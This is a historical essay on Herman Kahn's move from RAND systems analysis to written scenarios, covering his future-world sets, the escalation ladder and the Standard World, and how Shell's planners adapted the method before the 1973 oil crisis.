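# Herman Kahn and the origins of scenario planning

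## Why Herman Kahn turned from calculation to written scenarios

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist and nuclear strategist who made written scenarios a practical planning tool. A scenario is a plausible story about a hypothetical sequence of events, written to explore a possible future, not to predict one. Kahn's early scenarios dealt with nuclear war. Oil companies, governments and artificial intelligence researchers have since used scenarios too.

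In 1947 the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that grew out of an Air Force project on future war, hired Kahn, then 25, as a mathematical physicist. In 1960 he published *On Thermonuclear War*, a 668-page argument that nuclear war could happen and that a country could survive it. The book sold 14,000 copies in two months. The mathematician James R. Newman, reviewing it for *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". In 1961 Kahn left RAND and, with Max Singer and others, founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank north of New York City that worked first for the military and later for civilian agencies and companies. The work that planners now associate with Kahn, including the escalation ladder and the Standard World, dates from his years at Hudson, but the dissatisfaction with calculation that led to it began at RAND.

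### Systems analysis at RAND

RAND's characteristic product was systems analysis, a method of comparing whole weapon systems and policies, at first mostly by calculation. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, set out how it worked. The memorandum is a nearly verbatim record of an afternoon's lecture and workshop for Air Force audiences, which Kahn gave with a RAND colleague, Irwin Mann. (Its cover carries the date June 1957; some later writers give 1956.)

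Kahn and Mann contrasted systems analysis with the operations research of the Second World War. Wartime analysts worked on narrow questions, such as how many ships to put in a convoy or how to aim depth charges. They knew the equipment and the objective, and they often improved on established practice. They would have had less to offer Admiral Nelson. His flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old and his officers had spent their careers with such ships, so experience served him well enough. Systems analysts had to recommend forces for five, ten or fifteen years ahead without knowing what equipment would exist, what the political situation would be or, sometimes, what the forces were for.

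Analysts in early RAND studies handled this problem by comparing thousands of possible systems under idealised conditions and picking the best. Kahn later made fun of the pride some colleagues took in their computers. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reprints a passage from *On Thermonuclear War* in which an imaginary analyst asks whether anyone wants to argue with an electronic machine backed by all the resources of modern science, and Kahn answers "Yes."

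### Monte Carlo, and what repetition cannot fix

This was an insider's mockery, since Kahn was RAND's expert on Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates odds by repeated random trials. Kahn and Mann explained it with a game of solitaire. One way to find the chance of winning is to go through every possible order of the cards, count the orders that lead to a win, and divide by the total. But a 52-card deck has about 8 × 10^67 orders, far too many to check. The other way is to play a thousand games and use the share of wins as the estimate. The likely size of the error depends only on the true chance of winning and the number of games. For a game that the player wins about half the time, a thousand games give a "probable error" of about 0.01, meaning that half of all such estimates would miss by more than that. Playing four times as many games would halve the probable error.

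A bombing raid can replace the card game as an example. In the workshop, twelve planes (eight bombers and four escorts) attacked an enemy. Each plane had a 0.51 chance of getting through the outer defences. On average about six planes get through, but exactly six do so less than a quarter of the time, and the damage also depends on which of them are bombers. So the class drew random numbers to decide what happened to each group. In the first trial, two bombers and two escorts passed the outer defences, one bomber then reached its airfield, and its bomb destroyed a fifth of the target system. Average destruction over four such trials was 0.23, compared with 0.29 from the full calculation.

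More trials would have closed that gap, which came from luck, but they would not have tested the 0.51. That figure came from a formula of the form e^(−F/B), where B is the number of attackers and F is the number of planes the defence could expect to shoot down out of a very large force. To justify the formula, Kahn and Mann assumed that each defending fighter makes one pass, that every pass kills, and that the fighters choose their targets independently. For twelve attackers, 0.51 corresponds to about eight fighters. If a pass kills only half the time, the formula gives each plane a chance of about 0.72 of getting through, and between eight and nine do so on average. A simulation that still used 0.51 would settle on about six, and a million runs would reduce the random variation without correcting that error.

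Kahn and Mann concluded from cases like this that making a problem tractable often meant simplifying it so far that the result was worth less than "almost any reasonable intuitive judgment" by someone who had looked at the actual problem. Others in the field were uneasy too. Fosbrook recounts that the mathematician B. O. Koopman lectured the Operations Research Society of America on the field's fallacies in 1956, and that Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics department, agreed that policymakers relied too heavily on fast computers.

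*Techniques of Systems Analysis* describes one form of this problem, "modelism", and Kahn and his co-author admitted in it that they had made the mistake themselves. They had proposed that bombers wait until they were past the outer defences before choosing targets and tactics, so that commanders could regroup the surviving planes. In the model, this increased the damage the bombers did. But the model treated the outer defences as a thin wall with safe air behind it. Real defences had depth, and planes that circled to regroup would spend longer under fire and suffer heavier losses. The same model had been adequate for deciding how to divide a budget between planes and bombs.

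*Ten Common Pitfalls*, a companion paper by Kahn and Mann that Fosbrook dates to 1957, put modelism first among the pitfalls. It described analysts as "enamored of intellectual and mechanical gadgets", including game theory, high-speed computers and Monte Carlo itself. Kahn and Mann feared that people who loved these gadgets would drift towards questions the gadgets could answer and neglect the "mathematically untidy" ones on which policy depended, though they did not want to ban the gadgets.

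### Statistical and real uncertainty

Kahn and Mann's most useful distinction, between *statistical uncertainty* and *real uncertainty*, explains why those questions were untidy. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation, as with dice or an honest roulette wheel. Analysts can handle it with probability, which only adds arithmetic. Real uncertainty concerns assumptions and objectives. It exists because people have different beliefs and goals and are, Kahn and Mann added, "more often than not" ignorant.

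Kahn and Mann accepted that a single person might put a personal number on the probability of war next year and calculate with it as if it described a roulette wheel. A group generally could not, because its members would choose different numbers and had no good way of reaching a useful consensus. Usually the best an analyst could do was to find limits between which most reasonable people would place the probability. Disagreement about aims had much the same effect. One official cares most about deterring a war, another about winning it, and another about how many civilians survive it, and more data will not reconcile them.

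The enemy added to the difficulty by reacting to one's plans. Kahn and Mann advised designing against an opponent who was "bright, knowledgeable, and malevolent", while staying ready to take advantage if the opponent turned out to be none of these.

In 1957, before Kahn turned to scenarios, he and Mann proposed to deal with real uncertainty through contingency design. This meant choosing a system that performs tolerably in many circumstances over one that performs best in a single expected case. In their example, a country has $60 million to add to its air defences. Their own plan spent it all on sheltered airfields, and a rival plan spent it all on defending the surrounding area. The rival plan did slightly better against a small attack, with 68 percent of the target surviving rather than 66, but against a large attack it saved 8 percent and the shelters saved 24. A supporter of the rival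 plan might reply that a large attack was very unlikely. Kahn and Mann thought they did not need to dispute that estimate, only to persuade the supporter not to rely on a large attack never coming.

The argument is clever because it works without an agreed probability. But it requires a list of contingencies worth insuring against, and a sceptical general could fairly ask how any of them would come about.

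### What a written scenario added

History offered little help with that question for nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states had fought each other. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Kahn called thermonuclear wars "unexperienced events" and added that the crises that might lead to them were almost as unfamiliar. Galison (2014), in *The Future of Scenarios*, treats this lack of precedent as the reason Kahn needed scenarios.

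By Fosbrook's account, RAND analysts began writing scenarios in the late 1950s to supply "relatively plausible contexts" for thinking about future weapons and strategies. The bombing exercise lacked such a context. It starts with twelve planes already on their way and leaves out who started the war, what quarrel led to it, how much warning there was, and whether either government was trying to stop it. Any of these could decide whether the planes were still on their runways when the enemy struck.

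Kahn and Anthony Wiener, a Hudson Institute colleague, later reduced the job of a scenario to two questions in *The Year 2000* (1967): how a hypothetical situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent the process, divert it or help it along. The second question makes a scenario useful to a planner. A simple story of how a war begins follows one course of events, but asking what else the people involved could have done at each step identifies decisions the reader may one day have to make.

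A comic dialogue from the 1962 book, which Galison reproduces, shows how this differs from calculation. A Soviet general tells Premier Khrushchev that if he presses three hundred buttons, the country will probably escape unharmed and will certainly suffer less than it did in the Second World War. The attack looks attractive on those numbers, but Khrushchev starts to think through the steps. The Americans are on fifteen-minute alert, so one spy or defector would ruin everything. The general replies that he has kept Ukrainians out of the force and threatened the officers' families. Khrushchev then imagines telephoning the order to fire. The officer pretends that the line is bad, and when Khrushchev threatens to have him boiled in oil, thanks him for the order not to fire. The scene is a caricature, as Galison observes, but it shows that the general's estimate left out the risk that frightened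 subordinates would disobey.

Kahn claimed that scenarios made analysts deal with details they could avoid in abstract discussion, and let them show in a single account how psychology, politics and military events affected each other. He also said scenarios countered what he called "carry-over thinking", the habit of planning for 1975 as though it would resemble 1945.

None of this makes a scenario more likely to be true than a simulation. One bad assumption about how an officer or a government will behave can ruin a scenario as thoroughly as a wrong probability of 0.51 ruins a thousand trials. But the assumption is written in ordinary language, so a diplomat or a general who could not check the formula can still object that no government would act that way. This matters a good deal under real uncertainty, where the difficulty is disagreement over assumptions.

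Accounts differ on how completely Kahn gave up the computer. Fosbrook describes the Hudson Institute as producing narratives in place of computer forecasts. The journalist Art Kleiner writes in *The man who saw the future*, a 2003 strategy+business profile of the Shell planner Pierre Wack, that by the mid-1960s Kahn was producing dozens of possible forecasts, often with the help of mainframes. Kahn had always objected to calculations whose assumptions were hidden, so the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to.

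### Where the word came from

The usual story credits the name "scenario" to Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND. According to Mechanical Dolphin's blog essay *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), Rosten took an old Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film and applied it to the RAND analysts' projections. Kleiner tells much the same story in strategy+business and adds that Kahn spent time with film people near RAND's offices.

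Neither account cites a letter, a memorandum or anyone's recollection. Both are also vague about when it happened. Kleiner says Kahn was telling such stories in the late 1940s, about ten years before Fosbrook says RAND analysts were producing scenarios. The borrowing from film is easy to believe, and it appears without Rosten in the scholar Peter Scoblic's interview in Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020). Rosten's role is best treated as a plausible anecdote.

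Galison traces the practice of writing scenarios to war gaming, in which players had long received a written description of the situation before they began. According to the website OPAnalytics, a 1966 report on war gaming at the US Naval War College noted that the word "scenario" was starting to appear beside or in place of the older phrase "general situation".

### The French school

Writers often call Kahn the father of scenario planning. The title fits the step-by-step written narratives known as scenarios, but it gives him too much credit for the broader practice of setting out alternative futures for decision-makers, which others were developing at the same time. RAND also credits his colleague Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the Delphi technique for bringing a panel of experts towards consensus.

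In France, the philosopher and administrator Gaston Berger founded a centre for *la prospective*. The article *Scenario planning* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes Berger's scenarios as normative, meaning that they portrayed a desirable future to guide officials in making policy. Kahn usually started from the present and traced how events might lead to terrible outcomes, looking for points where those outcomes could be avoided. Berger's *prospective* appeared in book form in 1964, three years before *The Year 2000*.

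Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political thinker, started the Futuribles project in the early 1960s. Its name combines the French words for "possible futures", and it commissioned essays on them from scholars in many countries. In *The Art of Conjecture*, published in French in 1964, Jouvenel argued that the future cannot be known because it does not yet exist and human choices will help to make it. He thought people could only conjecture about it, and that they should give their reasons in public so that others could dispute them. According to Andersson (2012), Helmer believed that the future could now leave utopian fantasy and superstition behind and enter "the halls of science". Although Kahn had specialized in Monte Carlo methods, his view on this question was closer to Jouvenel's than to that of his colleague Helmer.

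## How Kahn built scenarios and sets of future worlds

A planner who reads only one scenario may prepare only for that one. Kahn thought American analysts had already narrowed their attention in this way when they studied nuclear war. In *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, Kahn (1963) recalled that he and other researchers had polled analysts on the most likely ways for a thermonuclear war to start. Most ranked wars that began in a very tense crisis highest, whether inadvertent or started by a deliberate Soviet or American strike. They ranked the same three kinds of war lower when they began in a normal situation. Yet Kahn estimated that in the 1950s about 90 percent of professional attention had gone to a deliberate Soviet strike in normal times and about 10 percent to an inadvertent war in normal times, leaving almost none for wars that began in a crisis.

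Kahn gave scenarios and war games some of the credit for correcting this. In the same report, which he edited for the Pentagon's research agency, he and his Hudson Institute colleagues described how to build sets of future worlds.

### From a list of factors to a set of worlds

In this method, a "world" is a description of the international situation at some future date, and scenarios are the stories that lead to it or start from it. According to Fosbrook, who worked from the 1963 report, analysts began by listing factors under headings such as political and military. The political list for the 1970s included a population explosion, nuclear stalemates, frustrated expectations, racism and the ban-the-bomb movement. Analysts also listed economic and technical factors. Kahn wanted them to write down their assumptions about all these factors before going further.

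Analysts then chose a way to generate worlds. The simplest was to extrapolate, for example by projecting population and food production forward to see whether mass starvation lay ahead. They could also start with actors and look for an environment to put them in, or do the reverse. If the subject was the spread of nuclear weapons, one analyst might begin with a government that wanted a bomb and ask what sort of world would let it have one. Another might begin with the collapse of NATO and ask which governments would then want bombs. Analysts could also pick a future they wanted and work backwards to the present, or build an abstract model and change its variables. Kahn admitted that he had drawn the lines between these approaches arbitrarily.

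Each world got a label, which in Hudson's early sets was a Greek letter and a number. Alpha-1 to Alpha-6 were variations on a "Mostly Peaceful and Prosperous" theme, and Beta-1 to Beta-5 had "Many Structural Stresses". The analysts then went through the factors in every world in roughly the same way. If the description of Alpha-1 covered China's nuclear forces, the description of Beta-3 had to cover them too. Otherwise a reader could not tell whether China mattered less in Beta-3 or the author had forgotten to mention it.

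Kahn's earlier answer to real uncertainty was contingency design, but it lacked a list of dangers, which the future worlds supplied. Kahn reported that Hudson had used one set of worlds, made for the Air Force, to look for command-and-control problems that might arise in crises. The staff also made a card catalogue of shorter descriptions to teach students the method.

### What Kahn took from Merton

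Kahn borrowed the word "paradigm" in the report's title from Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University. He used it to mean an explicit, structured set of assumptions, definitions, typologies, conjectures, analyses and questions. This differed from the meaning Thomas Kuhn had just made famous in his history of scientific revolutions. Kahn placed a paradigm between a metaphor, which is looser, and a model, which is more exact and easier to analyse.

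Merton gave five reasons for setting out sociological ideas as paradigms, and Kahn quoted them at length in 1963 and again in *The Year 2000*. As Fosbrook summarises them, a paradigm puts the main concepts where readers can inspect them together, makes assumptions explicit, lets later researchers build on earlier work, helps them spot problems, and brings some of the rigour of quantitative work to qualitative analysis.

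Making assumptions explicit mattered most to Kahn, because he had sat on committees where experts kept theirs hidden. He described technical advisers who argued that missile defence would not work, when they really feared that it might work too well and speed up the arms race. Other experts called a conventional defence of some region infeasible because they thought it undesirable. A paradigm with separate places for "can we build it?" and "should we?" makes it harder to pass off one kind of objection as the other. But it helps much less with an assumption that everyone shares, since nobody thinks to write it down for debate.

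### The escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn also used an explicit list to describe the course of a single crisis. His escalation ladder has 44 rungs, each a recognisable level of conflict or a step a government might take, arranged roughly from least to most dangerous. The online encyclopedia entry *Herman Kahn* lists some of the middle rungs, including breaking off diplomatic relations, a large conventional war, "Barely Nuclear War", a limited evacuation of about 20 percent, and a local nuclear war fought as an example to the other side.

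In a passage that the Hudson Institute quotes from his books, Kahn wrote that he made the ladder mainly to give strategists a convenient list of options in a two-sided confrontation. Many paths led from a minor crisis to all-out war, he wrote, and neither side was bound to follow any of them. A scenario can trace one of these paths, and its author can use the ladder to see which rungs the story skipped. At each rung, an analyst can ask how the other side would respond and whether there is a way back down.

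Kahn observed that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by increasing its effort, as long as the other did not match the increase. So fear of an excessive reaction would generally deter a government more than the drawbacks of the step itself. Before ordering a partial evacuation, for instance, the government would have to consider whether the enemy would see it as a precaution or as preparation for an attack.

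The ordering also shows where people recognise a limit. Kahn thought that the clearest line, once a war had begun, was between using nuclear weapons and not using them. He believed that two or three uses would seriously weaken it, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after a second or later use than after the first. A government that crossed the line for tactical convenience would therefore lose a limit that might have protected it in later crises.

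Kahn believed that discussion of this sort changed minds, and as evidence he described how audiences answered when he asked what the American president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York City. By 1965 hardly anyone expected the president to order an immediate all-out attack, and the great majority wanted him to use the Hot Line to Moscow. Kahn thought that five years earlier most would have chosen some large response without talking to the Soviets. He credited both serious and fictional treatments of the subject for the change. But the Cuban missile crisis had happened in between, and the Hot Line dated only from 1963, so it is hard to know how much the discussion contributed.

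In *Herman Kahn*, a lecture recording from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the person introducing Kahn joked that some critics called the ladder "the Jack in the Beanstalk method". A more serious problem is that Kahn chose the order of the rungs himself. An opponent might find an evacuation more alarming than a small battle, or might not see a particular step as a step.

### The Standard World

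Kahn's best-known set of future worlds came out of a civilian project, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000, led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. The Academy invited Kahn to join in 1965. He and Anthony Wiener wrote "The Next Thirty-Three Years" for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, and expanded the material into a book, *The Year 2000*, the same year.

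Kahn and Wiener began with what they called a "multifold trend", which had thirteen parts:

1. an increasingly worldly culture
2. middle-class, bureaucratic and "meritocratic" elites
3. growing scientific and technical knowledge
4. organised research and innovation
5. worldwide industrialisation
6. more affluence and leisure
7. population growth
8. a decline in farming, mining and other primary occupations
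9. urbanisation
10. literacy and education
11. greater capability for mass destruction
12. a faster tempo of change
13. the spread of all these trends to the whole world.

In the lecture in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Kahn said that these trends went back up to a thousand years in Western culture, and he hypothesized that they would last another thirty years. He counted Hitler's Germany as an ebb in them. He joked that he did not much notice ebbs and flows from his lofty position, though people caught in one would.

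Next, the authors estimated population, output and other quantities for the year 2000, and combined them with the trends into a surprise-free projection, a picture of the future without major shocks. The Daedalus article gives American output in 1965 as $692 billion. By 2000, in 1965 dollars, it might be nearly $4,000 billion or less than $1,500 billion, which correspond to annual growth of about 5 percent and about 2 percent. Their best estimate was near the top of the range. They expected 6.4 billion people in the world, where a naive projection gave 7.2 billion. (The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.)

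The choice of starting data matters a great deal. In a later essay on the Hudson Institute's website, Kahn gave the example of a country that has grown at 2 percent a year for a long time but at 6 percent for the last ten years. Over thirty-three years, its economy would nearly double at the lower rate and grow to almost seven times its size at the higher one. Kahn thought an analyst could choose between the rates only by judging what had caused the faster growth and whether it would last. Fosbrook says Kahn generally opposed extrapolation because the changes that interested him were discontinuous. In the essay, though, Kahn called extrapolation and historical examples the two most basic methods for studying the future. He seems to have relied on trends for a baseline but distrusted them as a complete account of the future.

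The result was the Standard World, a prosperous future that Hudson used as its baseline for comparison. More than 90 percent of people would live in countries that had risen above the historical income range of $50 to $200 per person, but the absolute gap in living standards between rich and poor countries would have widened "abysmally".

### Eight variations

Kahn and Wiener then changed the Standard World in three directions to produce eight canonical variations, as the Daedalus article sets out:

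| Direction | Variations | Weapons and war | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More integrated | Stability-oriented; development-oriented | Arms control among almost all the powers | Sustained |
| More inward-looking | Eroded Communist movement; eroded democratic morale and some Communist dynamism; dynamic Europe or Japan | Almost as peaceful, with little arms control | Sustained |
| Greater disarray | Eroded Communist movement; dynamic Communist movement and some erosion of democratic morale; dynamic Europe or Japan | Troubled and violent, without a large central war | Sustained |

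The eleventh trend, greater capability for mass destruction, shows how the set works. Governments in all eight worlds can expect more destructive technology. In the two integrated worlds, they consult one another and limit their weapons by agreement. In the three inward-looking worlds, they have few such agreements but remain fairly peaceful, so a planner has to ask what is keeping the peace and whether it would survive a serious quarrel. In the three disarray worlds, there is also violence, and the planner has to ask what stops it from growing into a war between the major nuclear powers. The erosion of Communism appears in both an inward-looking world and a disarray world, so an American reader should not assume that a weaker rival would mean a safer world.

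Affluence, the sixth trend, is very different because it hardly changes from world to world. Kahn and Wiener assumed more or less sustained growth in all the major countries in every world. They considered making the integrated worlds grow fastest and the disarray worlds slowest, and thought this reasonable but not inevitable. So a company or a finance ministry could go through all eight variations without finding one that included a long depression.

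### Objections, and the problem of growth

One of several objections that Kahn and Wiener raised themselves was that their choice of futures was close to arbitrary. Over a long period, no course of events may look likelier than the others, and an analyst who waits for a reason to choose will end up like Buridan's ass, the animal in the philosophers' puzzle that starves between two equal heaps of hay. They replied in Daedalus that anyone who wanted to explore predictions at all had to "make them up" to some extent. Kahn had defended this more generally in *The Alternative World Futures Approach* (1966), a Hudson paper that Fosbrook quotes. He argued that a specific guess, even one with serious defects, was often better than a blank, which tended to stop people thinking.

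In the same issue of Daedalus, the strategist Fred Iklé warned that people who adopt a prediction merely to get past their indecision have to invent a difference between the alternatives. Once they have chosen, they tend to play down evidence that they chose badly. The warning applies to any baseline that an organisation has used for years, though Iklé was not writing about the Standard World.

Kahn and Wiener conceded that a surprise-free thirty-three years would be very surprising. They listed events from 1900 to 1933, including the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression, and doubted that any forecaster in 1900 would have predicted most of them. Their projection for 2000 excluded shocks such as China's economy growing by 10 percent a year, which is roughly how fast it grew from about 1980. They recommended that sceptics use the projection as a norm to compare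 with and disagree with.

This defence works as long as readers treat the baseline that way. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) notes that Kahn attached no probabilities to his scenarios. But Kahn and Wiener called the Standard World their "least improbable" future, and an executive could easily take that as a forecast.

Finally, they conceded that only a "Procrustean" theory would force the next ten or fifteen years into one theme, such as disarray. They expected themes to alternate or collide in reality, but kept each world simple so that readers could compare them. They also kept some things fixed across the set. Few borders changed among the older nations, and the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991, remained a major power throughout.

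The social philosopher William Irwin Thompson objected to the values behind the baseline. In *At the Edge of History* (1971), he argued that Kahn's projections favoured the growth of corporations and machines at the expense of individuals, society and the environment. According to Fosbrook, Thompson also accused Hudson of training leaders to treat expanding enterprise as the only measure of progress. Fosbrook thinks this is broadly true of the Standard World on its own, but points out that Hudson always presented it with the variations, which critics often ignore.

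The variations answer part of Thompson's charge, because a reader who saw all eight could not suppose that Hudson regarded peace, Western confidence or international cooperation as assured. But growth continues in every world, so the part of the charge about growth still stands. To test the assumption of growth, Hudson would have needed at least one variation in which output stopped rising, or in which people decided that more output was no longer worth the damage.

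Hudson's own writing partly supported Thompson. In *The First Task*, Kahn, Brown and Martel argued that a persuasive image of a desirable future was extremely important to morale and consensus, but insisted they wanted to improve morale only after convincing themselves that the image was true. Kahn and Martel (1974) also issued the baseline projection under its own title, *Hudson Standard World # 1*, with commentary for the institute's corporate programme.

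McLuhan and Nevitt (1972) made a cruder criticism in *Take Today*, calling the projections in *The Year 2000* merely quantitative and without human content. This is hard to reconcile with a list of trends that begins with culture, or with a lecture on the year 2000 in which Kahn discussed medieval painting at length.

### Scoring the hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* also listed one hundred technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. Unlike the worlds, these forecasts can be marked right or wrong, as Richard Albright did in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes his method. Eight experts from various scientific fields independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that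 had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 different degrees of wrong. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45 of the hundred passed. The panel gave its highest marks to cheap, high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. It gave its lowest marks to human hibernation, for hours or for months, the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

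Whether 45 percent is a poor score depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each item a responsible person could argue a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected at least ninety items to come true, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser chooses the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. If every item on the main list was above that range, at least 83 or so of the hundred should have come true.

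On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser acknowledges weaknesses in the scoring. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, and some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had happened. But vagueness is as likely to have helped Kahn and Wiener as hurt them, and even a generous allowance would leave a large gap. They may also have taken the list rather lightly. In Daedalus they explained that they had included the last fifty items partly to show how easily one could produce a hundred "almost certain" innovations.

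Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50 percent or less in each of the eight other fields. He asked whether steady trends such as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. The economist John Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Together these findings suggest that extrapolation did well where the trend continued and badly where it slowed, though Kahn and Wiener had listed both kinds of technology together as "very likely".

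Kahn and Wiener said little about machine intelligence in that list. In item 76 of the Daedalus version, they predicted that people would use computers for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design and, "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". They reserved items 26 to 50 for innovations that governments might want to restrain, and included automation in management and centralised personal records in that group, but not the intellectual collaborator.

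## How Shell changed the method, and what tests of it show

Royal Dutch/Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil group, was one of the Hudson Institute's corporate customers. Shell's planners became the best-known users of scenarios in business. Management writers still cite them as evidence that the method works, usually because they are said to have foreseen the 1973 oil crisis.

### From Hudson to Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system for planning the whole business six years ahead. The same year, according to Wilkinson and Kupers's *Living in the Futures* (2013), it gave Ted Newland, a company veteran, a cubicle in its London headquarters and told him to think about the future. By Fosbrook's account, Shell's executives had learned that Exxon was using Hudson's work on the year 2000. Newland began attending Hudson's seminars in 1967, as did Pierre Wack,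 an economist and former magazine editor who worked for Shell's French company. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archive at Oxford, both men also took part that year in an exercise Kahn led at Hudson to test whether growth could continue forever. Shell later helped pay for the corporate programme that Hudson set up in 1970, which had about a hundred company sponsors.

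The method's descent from Kahn is well documented, but it is harder to say how much of his content Shell adopted along with it. The best test case is a scenario called "Belle Epoque", which Shell's planners used for a world of high growth. They paired it with a gloomier "World of Internal Contradictions", in which governments intervened more and trade suffered. According to Shell figures published by the Boston Fed, output outside the Communist countries grew by 5 percent a year from 1973 to 1980 in the "Belle Epoque" scenario and by 3 percent in the other.

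Fosbrook considers the two scenarios "essentially taken verbatim" from Hudson, down to the style of the charts. *Ghost in a Shell* also traces both to Hudson, and treats the Belle Epoque as Hudson's Standard World renamed. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, remembers it differently. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he writes that the two scenarios first appeared in a Shell planning book of October 1974, and that Wack got the idea of a new Belle Epoque from Willis Harman, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute.

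Hudson was using the phrase by September 1974, when Kahn and Martel offered "Une Belle Epoque" as one of ten ways to look at the years 1975 to 1985. They compared the coming decade with the one before the First World War, and warned that the earlier period had included a major depression and ended in war. Harman may have encouraged Wack's enthusiasm, but Shell was a paying member of Hudson's corporate programme, so Hudson is the likelier source. Jefferson adds that only Wack and Newland took the optimistic scenario seriously, and most of the team thought the gloomier one more realistic.

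### What Shell kept and what it changed

In strategy+business, Art Kleiner calls Kahn's approach of the mid-1960s a "mechanistic smorgasbord" and thinks it was so complex that it would probably have died out if Wack and Newland had not taken it up at Shell. Wilkinson, who once worked on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, say that American practice came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French school concentrated on what ought to happen. They say Newland and Wack avoided both and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

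That may be a fair description of some American planners, but it fits Kahn badly, since he had not used probabilities either. Shell also kept Kahn's baseline. The first of its four 1971 scenarios was "surprise-free". Wack thought such a future rarely happened, but he considered the scenario essential because managers would reject the whole set if they did not recognise their own outlook somewhere in it.

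The evidence better supports Fosbrook's case for continuity in the form of the scenarios. Wack mainly changed how he chose them and whom he wrote them for. Kahn and Wiener had written for a wide readership, while Wack wrote for a few hundred managers in one company, whom he wanted to stop building refineries they would not need.

### Why the first scenarios failed

In *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Wack (1985) explained how two disappointments led him to this. The first was in France, where Shell's planners faced two obvious uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might open up its oil market or go on favouring national companies. Combining the two gave four scenarios. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and the planners had given managers no help in choosing between them.

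In London in 1971, Shell's planners wrote four scenarios: the surprise-free future, one in which the oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel, one in which economic growth halved, and one in which coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers asked, in effect, what they were supposed to do with them.

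Wack rejected planners' common explanation for this reaction, that managers cannot cope with uncertainty. He pointed out that these managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling where there might be no oil. For those decisions they could base their judgement on geological theory, surveys and comparisons with similar rock formations, but the scenarios presented uncertainties without any comparable information.

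Wack's remedy was to separate uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. He liked to illustrate this with the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that, so people in Benares can be warned in advance.

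He advised caution with the idea, since planners who misread a fact will draw the wrong conclusions from it. There are also seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, but they do rule out some futures. The planner can then build scenarios around the remaining uncertainties and show managers why certain comfortable outcomes are no longer possible.

### The oil case, 1971–1973

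To find the predetermined elements in the oil market, Shell's planners stopped varying totals and studied each country involved. Importing countries' need for oil had grown each year by about one million barrels a day for many years, and then by about two million. The planners expected much larger increases by the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, price controls were holding back natural gas, and nuclear plants were arriving too slowly, so even a 3 or 4 percent rise in American energy use would draw heavily on imports. Japan's economy was growing at 11 or 12 percent a year and its demand for oil at about 20 percent.

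Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East, and oil companies had assumed that it would. Wack's team asked whether the governments there would want to supply it. The team expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, as production overtook new discoveries. Under all four of the 1971 scenarios, the number of years that Iran's oil would last fell quickly. A government in that position would do better to raise the price than to pump more, and Wack wrote that "if we were Iranian, we would behave the same way."

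Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income. Company plans implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. The surplus money would sit in foreign banks losing value to inflation, while oil left in the ground would keep its value. Wack concluded that no country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend, so none had a motive to produce all the oil the forecasts required.

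This is a good argument, and it differs from the 1971 scenarios, in which a high tax on oil was one possibility among four. By 1972 the planners could say why the producers would restrict supply in any of those four futures, so the main uncertainties left were when they would do it, how far the price would rise and how the importing countries would react.

In September 1972 they presented six scenarios to top management in two families:

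| Scenario | What it assumed |
|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted, and governments intervene |
| A3 | Supply is disrupted, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | About ten years of low growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions, and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Oil companies find and produce enough oil for everyone |

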